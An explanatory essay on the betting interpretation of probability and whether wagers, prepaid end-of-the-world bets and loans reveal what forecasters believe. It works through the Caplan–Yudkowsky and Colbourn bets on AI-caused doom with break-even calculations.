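# Bets and prediction markets as evidence of what forecasters believe about catastrophic risk

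## Why would a bet show what someone believes?

The betting interpretation of probability equates the strength of a person's belief with the odds at which they would bet on it. On this view, someone who would risk one dollar to win four if it rains tomorrow, but would refuse any worse terms, believes that rain has a 20% probability. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey developed the idea in *Truth and probability*, an essay written in 1926 and published after his death (Ramsey, 1931). He argued that the odds a person finds acceptable measure their degrees of belief, and he set out axioms of choice from which the laws of probability follow. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed his own betting system at about the same time.

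Economists have tended to prefer inferring beliefs from bets to asking people for their opinions, because a choice with money on it should reflect the beliefs a person is ready to act on. Outside economics, people who forecast human extinction or a lesser catastrophe are often challenged to bet on it. Commentators then treat these wagers, along with market prices and interest rates, as evidence of what forecasters or investors really think. Judging how good that evidence is requires knowing what a bet can show in much simpler cases.

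### From odds to a probability

Suppose a bettor stakes s dollars on an event. She wins w dollars if it happens and loses her stake if it doesn't. If she gives the event probability p, her expected gain is p × w − (1 − p) × s. This is zero when p = s / (s + w), which is the bet's break-even probability. For one dollar risked to win four, it is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. At odds of x to y, a winner gains x/y dollars for each dollar staked (*Betting odds*, 2015), so the break-even probability is y / (x + y). A bet at 50 to 1 therefore breaks even at 1/51, a little under 2%.

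Accepting such a bet puts a bound on the bettor's probability but doesn't reveal its exact value. The woman who risks one dollar to win four thinks the event is at least 20% likely, but she may think it is 21% or 99% likely. De Finetti's system finds her probability by offering her many bets at different odds and seeing where she switches from accepting to declining. A single public wager rarely identifies that point.

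A challenger can still choose odds that only a very confident person should accept. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Let's become a nation of bettors* imagines an uncle who declared there was no way Donald Trump would lose the 2020 election. An even-money bet would commit the uncle only to a probability above 50%, far less than he claimed. If the challenger asks for odds of 10 to 1, the uncle has to risk ten dollars to win one, and he should accept only if he puts Trump's chances above 10/11, or about 91%.

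In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens. A buyer who pays 30 cents risks 30 cents to win 70, so her break-even probability is 30%. People who think the event is more likely than that have a reason to buy, and people who think it is less likely have a reason to sell. Their trades move the price until the two sides balance, and observers customarily read a price of 30 cents as a probability of 30%. Any one purchase at that price again shows only that the buyer thinks the event is at least 30% likely.

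This arithmetic assumes prompt and certain payment. A dollar next year is worth less to most people than a dollar today. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a person or a market marks down future payments (after inflation, unless the text says otherwise). At a discount rate of 5%, a contract that is sure to pay $1 in a year is worth about 95 cents now, so its price is lower than its probability, and the gap becomes large over decades. Bettors also face counterparty risk, the risk that the loser of a bet does not pay. If the woman in the first example thinks her opponent has only an 80% chance of paying up, the prize she can expect if she wins falls from $4 to $3.20, and her break-even probability rises from 20% to about 24%.

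### When a dollar is worth more in one outcome than in another

Delay and default complicate the reading of a bet, but an observer can at least estimate them. A deeper difficulty arises because choices depend on probability multiplied by the value of the payoff. Let a be what an extra dollar is worth to the bettor if the event happens, and b what it is worth if the event does not happen. For small sums she should accept the bet when

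p × a × w ≥ (1 − p) × b × s,

which rearranges to

p / (1 − p) × a / b ≥ s / w.

The observer knows s and w, but can't separate the bettor's belief, p / (1 − p), from the relative worth of her money, a / b. The two enter only as a product, and infinitely many pairs give the same product. Reading the break-even probability as a limit on her belief assumes that a equals b.

Fire insurance shows how far off that assumption can be. Suppose a homeowner thinks her $300,000 house has a 1 in 500 chance of burning down this year. Her expected loss is $600, yet she pays $900 for full cover. As a bet on fire, the policy breaks even at a probability of $900 / $300,000, or 0.3%, which is one and a half times the 0.2% she believes. The policy is still a good purchase if she would need money so badly after a fire that a dollar would then be worth at least about one and a half times what it is worth in an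 ordinary year. Her neighbour, who values money equally in both cases but thinks the chance of fire is slightly above 0.3%, buys the same policy at the same price, so the purchase alone does not show which probability a buyer believes.

An observer could look up the homeowner's savings and correct for them, because most of the difference comes from her being poorer after a fire. Decision theorists worry more about cases of state-dependent utility, in which wealth stays the same and only its value to the owner changes. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives the example of an expert on a country's politics who expects a certain candidate to win, but dreads this so much that no payoff would matter to her afterwards. She will not bet on him at any odds, so a stranger who looks at her bets will wrongly conclude that she thinks he has no chance.

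Baccelli's main example, which goes back to letters between the decision theorists Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage, concerns a surgeon whose wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He thinks the two outcomes equally likely, but he will enjoy every dollar half as much if she dies. A $2 prize if the operation fails is therefore worth as much to him as a $1 prize if it succeeds. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to him either way will infer that he thinks success twice as likely as failure, and so will put his estimate of the chance of failure at 1/3 when it is actually 1/2.

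An observer can sometimes detect this by offering more bets. In another version of the story, the widower becomes cautious, so that the value of money to him grows only with its square root. If the prize is $100, he would rather bet on a 10% event that includes his wife's survival (10% × 100 = 10) than on the failure of the operation (50% × √100 = 5). With a $9 prize his preference flips, 0.9 against 1.5. When a ranking of likelihoods changes with the size of the prize, something besides belief is affecting the choices. But if the man merely enjoys money half as much after his wife's death, more bets won't reveal it, because he makes the same choices as a man who thinks failure 1/3 likely and values money the same either way. Baccelli describes this as the least known part of the problem and refers to a discussion by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane in 1990. Every choice stays the same if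 the probability of each outcome is multiplied by any positive factor, the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, and the value of money in each outcome is divided by the same factor. On Baccelli's analysis, an observer can then infer only that a person who cares at all about payoffs in some outcome gives it a probability above zero.

Ramsey tried to allow for this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, his method starts from an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth does not itself matter to the bettor, such as that a coin will land heads. If she does not care whether she gets the better prize on heads or on tails, she believes heads to degree one half. The death of a spouse and a nuclear war are not neutral, and Baccelli doubts that Ramsey's approach helps with such events, because its framework either cannot express the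 problem or runs into the same one.

Small stakes, which people often suggest, do not help either. Cutting the homeowner's bet to one dollar makes its effect on her wealth negligible, but she would still receive that dollar after a fire, when she needs money more. *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs Through Betting Consistency*, a paper in *Management Science*, proposes checking whether the outcome that a person treats as halfway between two others stays the same when the bets concern a different event. This check should detect the cautious widower. No test on choices alone can detect the one who enjoys money half as much, because nothing in his choices reveals this. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices, such as preferences about hypothetical situations. Using them gives up much of the appeal of betting, because the observer must again rely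 on what people say about themselves.

### Betting as discipline

The best-known argument for betting is that a bet costs someone who is bluffing more than it costs someone who is not. This argument does not depend on measuring anyone's belief exactly. In the autumn of 2012, the statistician Nate Silver, who then wrote for the *New York Times*, had a model that made Barack Obama the clear favourite for re-election. The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet on the election?* reports that the television host Joe Scarborough said the race was 50-50 and called Silver a joke. Silver offered him a bet of $1,000, later $2,000, with the money going to the Red Cross. The newspaper's public editor disapproved. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), on the blog Marginal Revolution, that pundits ought to bet because betting costs bluffers more.

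A pundit who says 90% but believes 60%, and who has to buy at his stated odds, pays 90 cents for a contract he values at 60 cents. He expects to lose 30 cents on every contract, which is the size of the tax. If he believed the 90%, he would expect to lose nothing.

Tabarrok also answered the worry that a bet gives a forecaster a stake in the result. Silver should have been willing to take either side of a bet at the odds his model implied, then between 3 and 4 to 1, so a coin toss could decide which side he took. Better still, the newspaper could bet part of his salary on a randomly chosen side and tell him which only after the election. Willingness to take either side at the same odds also gives an estimate of the forecaster's probability, whereas accepting a single bet gives only an upper or lower limit. The bet Silver actually offered had equal stakes, so it committed him only to a probability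 above 50%.

*Accepting Betting* (2013) describes an experiment in which 795 participants answered factual questions about politics and gave less biased answers when they had something at stake. This supports Tabarrok's point about posturing, but the researchers did not show that the answers became more accurate, so it is weak evidence that betting produces better forecasts. A sincere forecast can still be inaccurate. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she gives 10% happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. One election could not have shown whether Silver's probabilities were well calibrated.

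The economist Noah Smith accepted much of this but disputed the inference from bets to beliefs. In *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, Smith (2013) described two bets he had made for pizza dinners. Another economist, Brad DeLong, gave him 50 to 1 against US inflation going over 5% by July 2015. Taken alone, that bet implies that Smith thought high inflation was at least 2% likely. But Smith had also taken the opposite side with Patrick Chovanec, giving him only 25 to 1.

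| Smith's winnings, in dinners | Inflation goes over 5% | Inflation stays under 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bet with DeLong | +50 | −1 |
| Bet with Chovanec | −25 | +1 |
| Both together | +25 | 0 |

Smith could not lose once he had made both bets, so he concluded that his bet with DeLong revealed nothing about what he expected. That conclusion is slightly too strong. Someone who cared only about average winnings and thought high inflation 50% likely would have kept the first bet, worth 24.5 dinners on average, and skipped the second, which cuts the average to 12.5. The pair hides Smith's belief only if he also valued safety or had some other motive for the second bet, and he did have another motive, since he wanted to write about it.

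His more general point still holds. The risk of a bet depends on what else the bettor owns, and people often bet to hedge, that is, to offset a loss they would suffer anyway. A man with cash in the bank loses when prices rise, so he might bet on inflation without expecting it. Smith adds that he might bet on a politician he dislikes so that he would be partly compensated if she won.

Risk aversion distorts refusals as well. Suppose a woman with $50,000 in savings thinks an event 25% likely and can risk $20,000 to win $80,000. The bet breaks even at 20%, so by her estimate it would gain her $5,000 on average. But if equal percentage changes in wealth matter equally to her, as economists commonly assume, she should still turn it down, because a 75% chance of losing two fifths of her savings outweighs a 25% chance of winning $80,000. She should accept a chance to risk $20 to win $80. When bets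 are small, however, other motives take over. Smith says that he bet with DeLong largely to publicise how low inflation was and to have an excuse for pizza. Cowen, in a post that appears with Tabarrok's reply in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, likens small personal bets to loyalty to a sports team. Small sums also hardly matter to a well-off person, as an essay on Econlib points out.

Tabarrok answered that bets usually, but not necessarily, reveal beliefs. Smith's trick required a second opponent who would offer different odds on the same question, and most personal bets have no such opponent. Tabarrok had once bet Bryan Caplan, an economist well known for his public bets, on how an expert would answer a particular question, and neither of them could have offset that bet in a market. Caplan argues in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, on Bet On It, that people keep separate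 mental accounts in any case, so a bet on one question reveals more about what someone believes on that question than a whole investment portfolio does. He adds on Econlib that someone can predict a fall in unemployment and have no interest in stock options without being inconsistent, because share prices may already reflect the same prediction.

This defence seems about right for elections and inflation figures, where Smith's pair of bets looks like a curiosity. It is much weaker when the event itself changes what money is worth, because then a bet can fail to show what the bettor believes even without a second opponent. Someone who expects human extinction and is offered a bet on it that pays out afterwards is in the same position as Baccelli's election expert. No prize would be worth anything to her in that outcome, so she should refuse at any odds, however sure she is. Bettors on extinction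 have therefore turned to the prepaid bet, in which the person who expects survival hands over the money at the start.

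## How can two people bet on the end of the world?

An ordinary bet on extinction can't reward the person who predicted it, because the bet is part of the world and ends with it, as the short web essay *Loans are bets on doom* points out. A prepaid bet avoids this problem. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, a post about a later wager with Greg Colbourn, sums up the idea as "The optimist prepays the pessimist." The pessimist gets extra money to spend now and pays it back, with a good deal on top, only if the world doesn't end. An earlier online discussion, *Betting on bad futures*, describes the same arrangement. The person who started the discussion had offered such bets to coworkers who feared, possibly because of a film, that the world would end later that year, but none of them had accepted.

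### The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet

The best-known bet of this kind is still open. In January 2017 Caplan sent $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer who fears that advanced AI will soon wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if nonaligned AI (roughly, AI that nobody controls and that does not share human aims) has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan calls Yudkowsky's fear fanciful in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*.

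Under the terms Yudkowsky wrote, Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth at the deadline. He also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, but not if someone builds an AI and merely releases it. If the world looks intact, both men will treat it as intact, regardless of any claims about simulations or a deceptive AI. If either man dies, his side of the bet passes to his heirs, but Yudkowsky's main heir has to pay only if they inherited more than $200 from him.

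Some of these clauses can never affect the payout. If a madman with an obedient AI kills everyone, Caplan wins the bet but collects nothing. He noticed this, and wrote that he would gladly have bet at the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he could not collect in any of those cases. The expected payoff therefore depends on the probability of "doom", which from here on means the world ending before 2030 for any reason.

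Yudkowsky said in a comment under Caplan's post that he wanted the bet in order to exploit Caplan's winning streak. He said he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one that the program AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and one that Donald Trump would not win the presidency, while Caplan kept winning his bets. He therefore asked Caplan to bet on the survival of the world, and the terms required Caplan to mention this motive in his announcement. Yudkowsky added that the bet did not necessarily reflect "a strong epistemic stance", though he thought people might draw conclusions from survival until 2030 having seemed the most he could reasonably ask for.

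This was presumably at least half a joke. One reader took it more seriously, reasoning that $100 is a small price for saving everyone if there is even a minuscule chance that Caplan's bets influence events. Someone who bets for that reason, or for fun, would do so at almost any probability of doom, so Yudkowsky's acceptance is weak evidence of his beliefs even before anyone calculates the implied odds.

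Caplan wrote that he saw the deal primarily as a bet that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year. At 5.5%, he could turn $100 into $200 by 2030 without betting against anyone. He thought rates were highly unlikely to get that high, but he considered this vastly more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

### The break-even probability

Let the optimist pay X now and the pessimist repay Y after T years, if the world still exists. The pessimist gives doom the probability p, and her discount rate is d, so that a dollar she is sure to pay in T years costs her 1 / (1 + d)^T dollars today. She receives X for certain and repays Y with probability 1 − p. She gains on average if

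X > (1 − p) × Y / (1 + d)^T,

which rearranges to

p > 1 − (X / Y) × (1 + d)^T.

The right-hand side is the break-even probability of the prepaid bet. The optimist gains if his own probability of doom is below the same expression, calculated with his own discount rate. For the Caplan–Yudkowsky bet, X / Y is one half and T is about 13.

| Discount rate | Value in 2017 of a certain $200 in 2030 | Break-even probability of doom |
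|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 | 50% |
| 2% | $155 | 35% |
| 3% | $136 | 27% |
| 5% | $106 | 6% |
| about 5.5% | $100 | 0% |

Each side stands to win or lose $100, so the break-even probability of doom is 50% for people who don't mind waiting 13 years for their money. Discounting at 3% a year lowers it to about 27%. At that rate, a pessimist who thinks doom 50% likely would expect to repay $68 in 2017 terms against the $100 she received, and an optimist who puts doom at 1% would expect to get back about $135. They can agree to the bet because each expects to gain more than $30.

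Caplan's acceptance of the bet is consistent with his stated view, but also with a far milder one. At a discount rate of 3%, it could show only that he thought doom was less than 27% likely. Even someone alarmed enough to give the world a one in five chance of ending by 2030 could have taken his side. Caplan claims that doom is vastly less likely than something he already considers highly unlikely, which on most readings would put it below 1%. To show that much confidence through this kind of bet, he would have to accept terms close to the worst his discount rate allowed. At 3%, those terms would be about $148 in 2030 for his $100, instead of $200.

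Taken at face value, Yudkowsky's acceptance instead implies a lower bound on his probability of doom, which is 27% if he discounts at 3% but only 6% if he discounts at 5%. If he discounts at 6%, a lower rate than people accept when they carry credit-card debt, he gains from the deal even if he is certain that the world will survive.

The formula also assumes that $200 would still matter to Yudkowsky in 2030 if he had to pay it. *Loans are bets on doom* uses "doom" to mean either the end of the world or a future so abundant that nobody cares about money, because both would have much the same effect on the bettor's finances. Someone who expects AI to make everyone enormously rich by 2030 would gladly take $100 now and pay $200 then. He would lose the bet in that future but hardly notice the payment, so he would take the same side as someone who expects to be dead.

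### A loan does the same job

In a comment under Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to pay back a mortgage if the world ends. He agreed that two prominent intellectuals might want to go on record with their predictions, but he thought that without the public debate the bet was just a loan.

The algebra bears him out. Suppose a bank will lend the pessimist X at a yearly rate i, with nothing to pay until the end of the T years. The repayment is then X × (1 + i)^T, and she makes it only if the world survives. The two ways of getting X today have these expected costs:

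bet: (1 − p) × Y / (1 + d)^T

loan: (1 − p) × X × (1 + i)^T / (1 + d)^T

Both contain the factor 1 − p and the same discounting, which cancel when she compares them. She should therefore prefer the bet only if Y is less than X × (1 + i)^T. A woman who thinks doom 2% likely should make the same choice between Caplan and the bank as one who thinks it 98% likely. On Caplan's terms, they should take his bet only if the bank charges more than about 5.5% after inflation.

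If Caplan would otherwise have saved the $100, his belief that he will survive also doesn't affect whether the bet is worth taking, because his savings would be as worthless after the end of the world as Yudkowsky's debt. He only has to compare the 5.5% that Yudkowsky pays with what he could earn elsewhere, so his remark that this was mainly a bet on interest rates is close to literally true. The bet is evidence of that belief only if he would otherwise have spent the $100 straight away.

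Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for forecasting that very powerful AI will arrive soon, has made the loan argument about his own position. When he first made it, he put the probability that the "point of no return" would come by 2030 at about 50%. Money would have no value to him after that, so he said he was better off with a low-interest loan than with a bet, however good the odds and even if the other side paid up front. This is too strong. If somebody could earn only 1% on savings while the bank charged Kokotajlo 4%, the two could agree on 2.5%, with $138 due after 13 years for $100 now, and both would do better than at the bank. But their gain would come from cutting out the bank, so the deal would work just as well between two people who agreed completely about the future.

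A bank loan at 6% interest would be clearly cheaper for Yudkowsky than the bet if inflation averages 2%. He would owe the bank about $213 after 13 years on a $100 loan, but he will owe Caplan about $259 in 2030 dollars, because Caplan's $200 rises with prices. One reader who made this comparison left the $200 unadjusted, so the loan seemed slightly more expensive. Ordinary loan rates are quoted before inflation, so the $213 needs no such adjustment.

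The same reader first hoped to repair the test by raising the repayment well above what any bank would charge. If Caplan had asked for $400, the break-even probability at a 3% discount rate would have risen to 63%, which seems high enough to test conviction. But a pessimist who can get a cheaper loan should take the loan instead, even if she thinks doom is 99% likely, so her refusal of the bet would not be evidence about her beliefs. The reader concluded that a bet on the end of the world yields no information about confidence unless the bettors are acting as if they did not understand basic finance.

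Yudkowsky had encountered this objection ten years before his bet with Caplan. In 2007 he suggested a bet between two people who expected the apocalypse in 2020 and 2030 respectively. The second would pay the first an ounce of gold a year until 2020, and the first would then pay back two ounces a year until 2030. The economist Robin Hanson replied that bets like this would just recover interest rates, which combine people's preference for having things sooner with their beliefs about whether they will ever have to pay. Yudkowsky accepted the point.

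The difficulty becomes clearer if doom is expressed as an extinction hazard, the probability per year that humanity ends, given that it has survived so far. The Caplan–Yudkowsky terms amount to a rate of about 5.5%. A pessimist who discounts at 3% breaks even at that rate if she believes in a hazard of about 2.3% a year. One who discounts at 5.5% breaks even if she believes in no hazard at all. Impatience and fear of extinction have the same effect on how much someone will promise to repay, and an observer who sees only the promise can't separate them. (Bond yields present the same problem on a larger scale.)

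### What borrowing can still reveal

The cancellation applies to the choice between a bet and a loan, but not to the choice between borrowing and not borrowing. Suppose the bank charges 4% interest after inflation and the pessimist discounts at 3%. The table shows her average gain, in today's dollars, from taking $100 now through a bet or a loan and repaying after 13 years, compared with doing neither.

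| Her probability of doom | Loan at 4% | Prepaid bet on Caplan's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$13 | −$36 |
| 10% | −$2 | −$23 |
| 30% | +$21 | +$5 |
| 60% | +$55 | +$46 |

The loan beats the bet in every row, as the algebra implies. But at these rates, she gains from the loan only if she thinks doom is more than about 12% likely. The reader who had given up on the bet as a source of information also made this point. If Yudkowsky had refused the bet, or insisted on keeping it small, that would still have been some evidence that he was less confident than he sounded, because someone who expects the apocalypse should welcome almost any chance to borrow. Caplan makes the same point when he writes that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years.

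A cheaper loan is also a poor reason to refuse the bet, unless the bank will lend as much as the pessimist wants. In the last row, she should take the loan and then the bet as well, at least while extra money is still useful to her. Banks rarely lend an individual much more than the value of their collateral, and someone without a steady income may get nothing. Loans that defer all payments to the end are even harder to get. *Loans are bets on doom* notes that lenders usually secure them on land, and that fewer banks have offered them since the 2008 financial crisis. Once the pessimist has borrowed all that banks will lend her, a private opponent may be the only lender left, and her probability matters again.

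Borrowing is some evidence of what a person believes, but it is hard to interpret because many people borrow for ordinary reasons, such as buying a house. Only borrowing beyond what a person would otherwise do is informative, and outsiders can seldom identify it. Kokotajlo says that his family has left its student debt unpaid because of his forecast, and that he bought his car on credit over the longest period he could get. He also says that he hasn't looked into more serious ways of borrowing, though he would accept a $10,000 low-interest loan if it took him no effort to get. His behavior is consistent with a sincere belief and a dislike of arranging loans, but also with a weaker belief.

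The probabilities cancel only if the event also wipes out both debts, as extinction would but lesser events would not. One would-be opponent offered Kokotajlo €10,000 in return for €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if artificial superintelligence had not arrived by some later date. He put his own chance of winning at 90% and expected his investments to return 5% a year, so he could wait at most ln(0.9 × 2) / ln(1.05), or about 12 years, to be repaid. The 90% stays in the calculation because his shares would not disappear when superintelligence arrived. But he also suspected that shares would grow faster than in the past and that his later donations would do less good, so he wanted his money back by about 2028, roughly four years away. Kokotajlo would then be paying about 19% a year, and the would-be opponent conceded that a loan would be better for him. Kokotajlo said that he did not expect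 to have to pay his loans back.

A commenter on Caplan's post, using the name "entirelyuseless", reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a nonaligned superintelligence and the world is not destroyed. Ignoring the delay, Yudkowsky expects to gain if he thinks that outcome is less than 1% likely. No bank offers a loan repayable only under those conditions, so this bet is more direct evidence of his view of AI than the better-known one. However, it doesn't show whether he thinks superintelligence would be deadly or that nobody will build it.

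### Where the repayment comes from

Yudkowsky himself has raised another objection to prepaid bets, which the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen has restated. The pessimist has to be able to pay if she loses, and the optimist has little reason to expect repayment if she spends his money and saves nothing. But if she sets the repayment aside, she has to leave twice what she received unspent until the world ends. She could have had more fun, or done more good, by spending her own money.

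Suppose, for example, that a pessimist has $1,000 in savings. Without the bet, she can spend all of it before the world ends. If she takes Caplan's $100 and keeps $200 in cash to repay him, she can spend only $900. Investing the reserve helps, since at 3% a year she needs to set aside only $136 to have $200 after 13 years, but that still leaves her with $964. She is $36 worse off whether the world ends or she has to hand over the reserve, so no probability of doom makes the bet worth taking. The bet could leave her better off only if her reserve earned more than 5.5% a year, and then it would do so whatever she believed.

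The usual answer is that she doesn't need to set anything aside, because she can repay out of later earnings. She spends the $100 now, and if the world is still intact in 2029, she works a little more or spends a little less to repay what she owes. If the world has ended by then, she has enjoyed the money and never had to repay it. The break-even formula describes this situation, so the bet does work in principle.

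The prepaid bet makes sense for fewer people than it seems to, though. A pessimist with savings she doesn't plan to spend before 2030 can get money more cheaply from them than from Caplan. Spending $100 of her savings now costs her the 3% a year it would have earned, while Caplan charges 5.5%. She should spend her savings first, then take whatever cheap loans she can get, and only then bet. The prepaid bet suits someone who has little left to spend but expects a good income later, or whose wealth is tied up in a pension or a house.

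Defenders of the bet reply that even unspent money is useful, because it makes bankruptcy less likely if something goes wrong in the meantime. That is true, and it could matter a good deal to someone with little money. For someone with ample savings, the added security of an extra $100 is worth very little, and she would pay $200 for it in most of the futures where she is still alive.

Timing causes a smaller problem. If the pessimist owes $200 on 1 January 2030, she has to save the money during 2029, when she thinks the world may still end. One suggestion is to give her a year after the deadline to pay, so that she can spend everything beforehand and start saving only once she knows she has lost. An objector asked how this differed from moving the whole bet back by a year. Under the suggestion, the deadline for doom stays the same, so she doesn't have to save while she still expects to win.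 At 3%, the extra year lowers the optimist's break-even probability only from 27% to about 24%. The arrangement works only if people can still earn wages in 2030, which some of those who worry about AI doubt.

Relying on later earnings also shifts the risk to the optimist, who now holds an unsecured promise from someone who doesn't expect to have to keep it. If he thinks that she will pay with probability r, given that the world survives, his condition becomes

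q < 1 − X / (r × Y) × (1 + d)^T,

where q is his own probability of doom. At a discount rate of 3% and with r at 90%, the limit on q falls from 27% to about 18%. If r is below about 73%, he should refuse even if he is certain that the world will survive. Ted Sanders, another of Caplan's commenters, thought that whether both parties or their estates would remember the bet, and bother to settle it, mattered more to its value than interest rates or the end of the world.

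Collateral can address both worries if the pessimist pledges something she would keep anyway. She can live in a mortgaged house until the world ends, but she can't use money in a locked account. For this reason, *Loans are bets on doom* ends by tentatively suggesting that pessimists who own land might consider a mortgage that defers as much interest and principal as possible.

None of this mattered much for Caplan and Yudkowsky's bet, because almost anyone with a job can find $200 in 13 years. But the extra $100 also did little for Yudkowsky in the meantime. A pessimist who wanted a stake large enough to change how they live would need a large income later or good collateral, and an opponent willing to trust one or the other for years.

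## What do accepted and refused bets say about sincerity?

Many of Yudkowsky's followers share his fears, but Caplan reports that for nine years none of them tried to make the same bet with him. In spring 2026 Greg Colbourn, an investor who wants to halt the development of advanced AI, did. He took $250 from Caplan and promised to pay back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030.

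Colbourn had already made a much larger bet with Vasco Grilo, a donor who considers extinction in the near future extremely unlikely. In 2024 Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn must transfer €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or to an organisation of Grilo's choice.

### The same odds over a shorter time

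In both bets Colbourn pays back twice the original sum, as Yudkowsky must under the terms that Caplan (2017) published. But Yudkowsky had 13 years, and Colbourn's bet with Caplan runs for only about 3.7. The repayment amounts to interest of nearly 21% a year after inflation, against about 5.5% in 2017. The break-even formula for prepaid bets gives these probabilities of doom:

| Discount rate | Yudkowsky's bet (13 years) | Colbourn's bet with Caplan (3.7 years) |
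|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | no minimum | 29% |
| 20% | no minimum | 2% |

"No minimum" means that the pessimist gains even if she is certain that the world will survive. At a 5% discount rate, someone who thought doom 6% likely could have taken Yudkowsky's side in 2017, but taking Colbourn's side makes financial sense only for someone who thinks doom at least 40% likely. A 40% chance over 3.7 years is equivalent to an extinction risk of about 13% a year, and very few people think the risk is that high. The bet with Grilo lasts almost exactly as long, so its break-even probabilities are nearly the same.

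The new bet's shorter term makes Caplan's acceptance less informative. He correctly calls it a much better deal for him than the 2017 bet. At a 5% discount rate, he should have taken the new bet even if he thought doom was 39% likely, but he should have refused the 2017 bet if he thought doom was more than 6% likely.

Colbourn's stated beliefs are roughly what the table requires. When he made the bet with Grilo, he expected artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across the board) within five years, and thought there was about a 90% chance that it would then kill everyone. He put the chance that he would never have to repay Grilo at about 50%. At a discount rate of 5%, he could expect to repay €8,400 in 2024 terms for the €10,000 he received, a gain of about €1,600. With no discounting, he could expect only to break even.

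### Colbourn's other reasons

That calculation assumes a discount rate of 5%, but Colbourn's explanations suggest that his was far higher. He said that $10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do much more good than $19,000 at the end of 2027. That implies a discount rate of at least 19% a year, and at 19% his bet with Grilo breaks even at a 5% probability of doom. He also said that a sum given to PauseAI now was worth far more than double the sum in 2028. If that is right, he gains from the bet at any probability of doom.

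His impatience is related to his fear, though. Money for a campaign against dangerous AI loses its value quickly only if the important decisions will be made soon, so his acceptance suggests he thought time was short. It is much weaker evidence of how likely he thought doom was. A donor who put the probability of doom at 5%, but believed early campaigning could prevent most of that risk, might have agreed to the same terms.

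Colbourn also expected his start-up shares and cryptocurrency to more than double by the time he had to pay, provided that humanity survived. Grilo's money gave PauseAI €10,000 without Colbourn having to sell any of them. If he was right about his investments, he could repay Grilo and still make a profit, which gave him a reason to bet that had nothing to do with extinction.

Several people told Colbourn that he should have borrowed the money instead. One calculated that he could borrow 10,000 to give to PauseAI and repay about 15,000 four years later, which would be cheaper than the bet whatever he believed. Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him because his only income was small and irregular rent from a property, on which he had once failed to get a mortgage. He said he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% at the time, but the rate might rise above 15%, and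 he could lose his collateral if the market fell by 50%.

Even so, that loan looks cheaper than the bet. After 3.67 years, he would owe about €14,200 on €10,000 at 10%, or €16,700 at 15%, while he owes Grilo €20,000 plus inflation. Avoiding the risk to his collateral was worth something to him, but he said his major motivation was to signal how seriously he took the danger. He thought a small sum would have had less impact because Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made a small bet, and he offered to go as high as $250,000. He would also have preferred an opponent who wanted AI development to go faster, since Grilo belonged to a community that largely takes the risk seriously.

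People who bet to advertise a belief may also hold it, so a bet's value as evidence of sincerity depends on how much it would cost someone who was bluffing. Someone who was sure that humanity would survive, and made both of Colbourn's bets for the attention, would lose about €6,700 in present value to Grilo and $167 to Caplan at a discount rate of 5%. The loss to Caplan would deter hardly anyone, but the loss to Grilo would deter most people who had no real fear of AI, though perhaps not a well-funded campaigner.

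Publicity can be added to the break-even formula as a sum V that the bettor would pay for it. She then gains if

p > 1 − ((X + V) / Y) × (1 + d)^T.

If the publicity from the bet with Caplan was worth only $167 to Colbourn, his break-even probability at a 5% discount rate falls from 40% to zero. A post on Caplan's blog is probably worth more than that to a campaigner. The bet with Grilo, at the same odds, is much better evidence of Colbourn's beliefs, because publicity would have to be worth forty times as much to fully explain why he accepted it.

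One critic thought it slightly bad for people to present a bet as a statement of belief when they expect to lose money and hope the publicity for their cause will make up for the loss. If this became common, observers could no longer learn much about anyone's beliefs from an accepted bet. As a more extreme example, the critic cited Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor who bet that Bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days and later conceded.

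Colbourn replied that he did not expect to lose money. He thought there was a 50% chance that doom would cancel the debt, and he expected his investments to more than double in the meantime. This answers the objection that the bet was financially bad, but it doesn't make the bet better evidence of his beliefs about doom. If the investments alone make the bet worthwhile, an optimist with the same investments should accept it too.

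### Trusting the loser to pay

Extinction played even less of a part in Grilo's decision. He guesses that the risk is about one in ten million a year, but he didn't need that figure to decide. He keeps his savings in a fund of global shares, which earned about 5% a year after inflation from 1900 to 2022. At that rate, €10,000 in the fund would become about €12,000 over the 3.67 years of the bet. Colbourn owes €20,000 if the world survives, so Grilo needed to expect only 60% of that payment for the bet to match the fund, and he expected 90%.

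As in Caplan's first bet, the risk of extinction cancels out, so someone who thought extinction 30% likely by 2028 could have reached the same answer. Grilo had once given mostly to a fund that supports AI safety but had come to prefer animal welfare. He estimated that the bet would raise about $8,700 in additional donations for animal welfare. His acceptance therefore shows that he trusted Colbourn and wanted a better return than the stock market offered.

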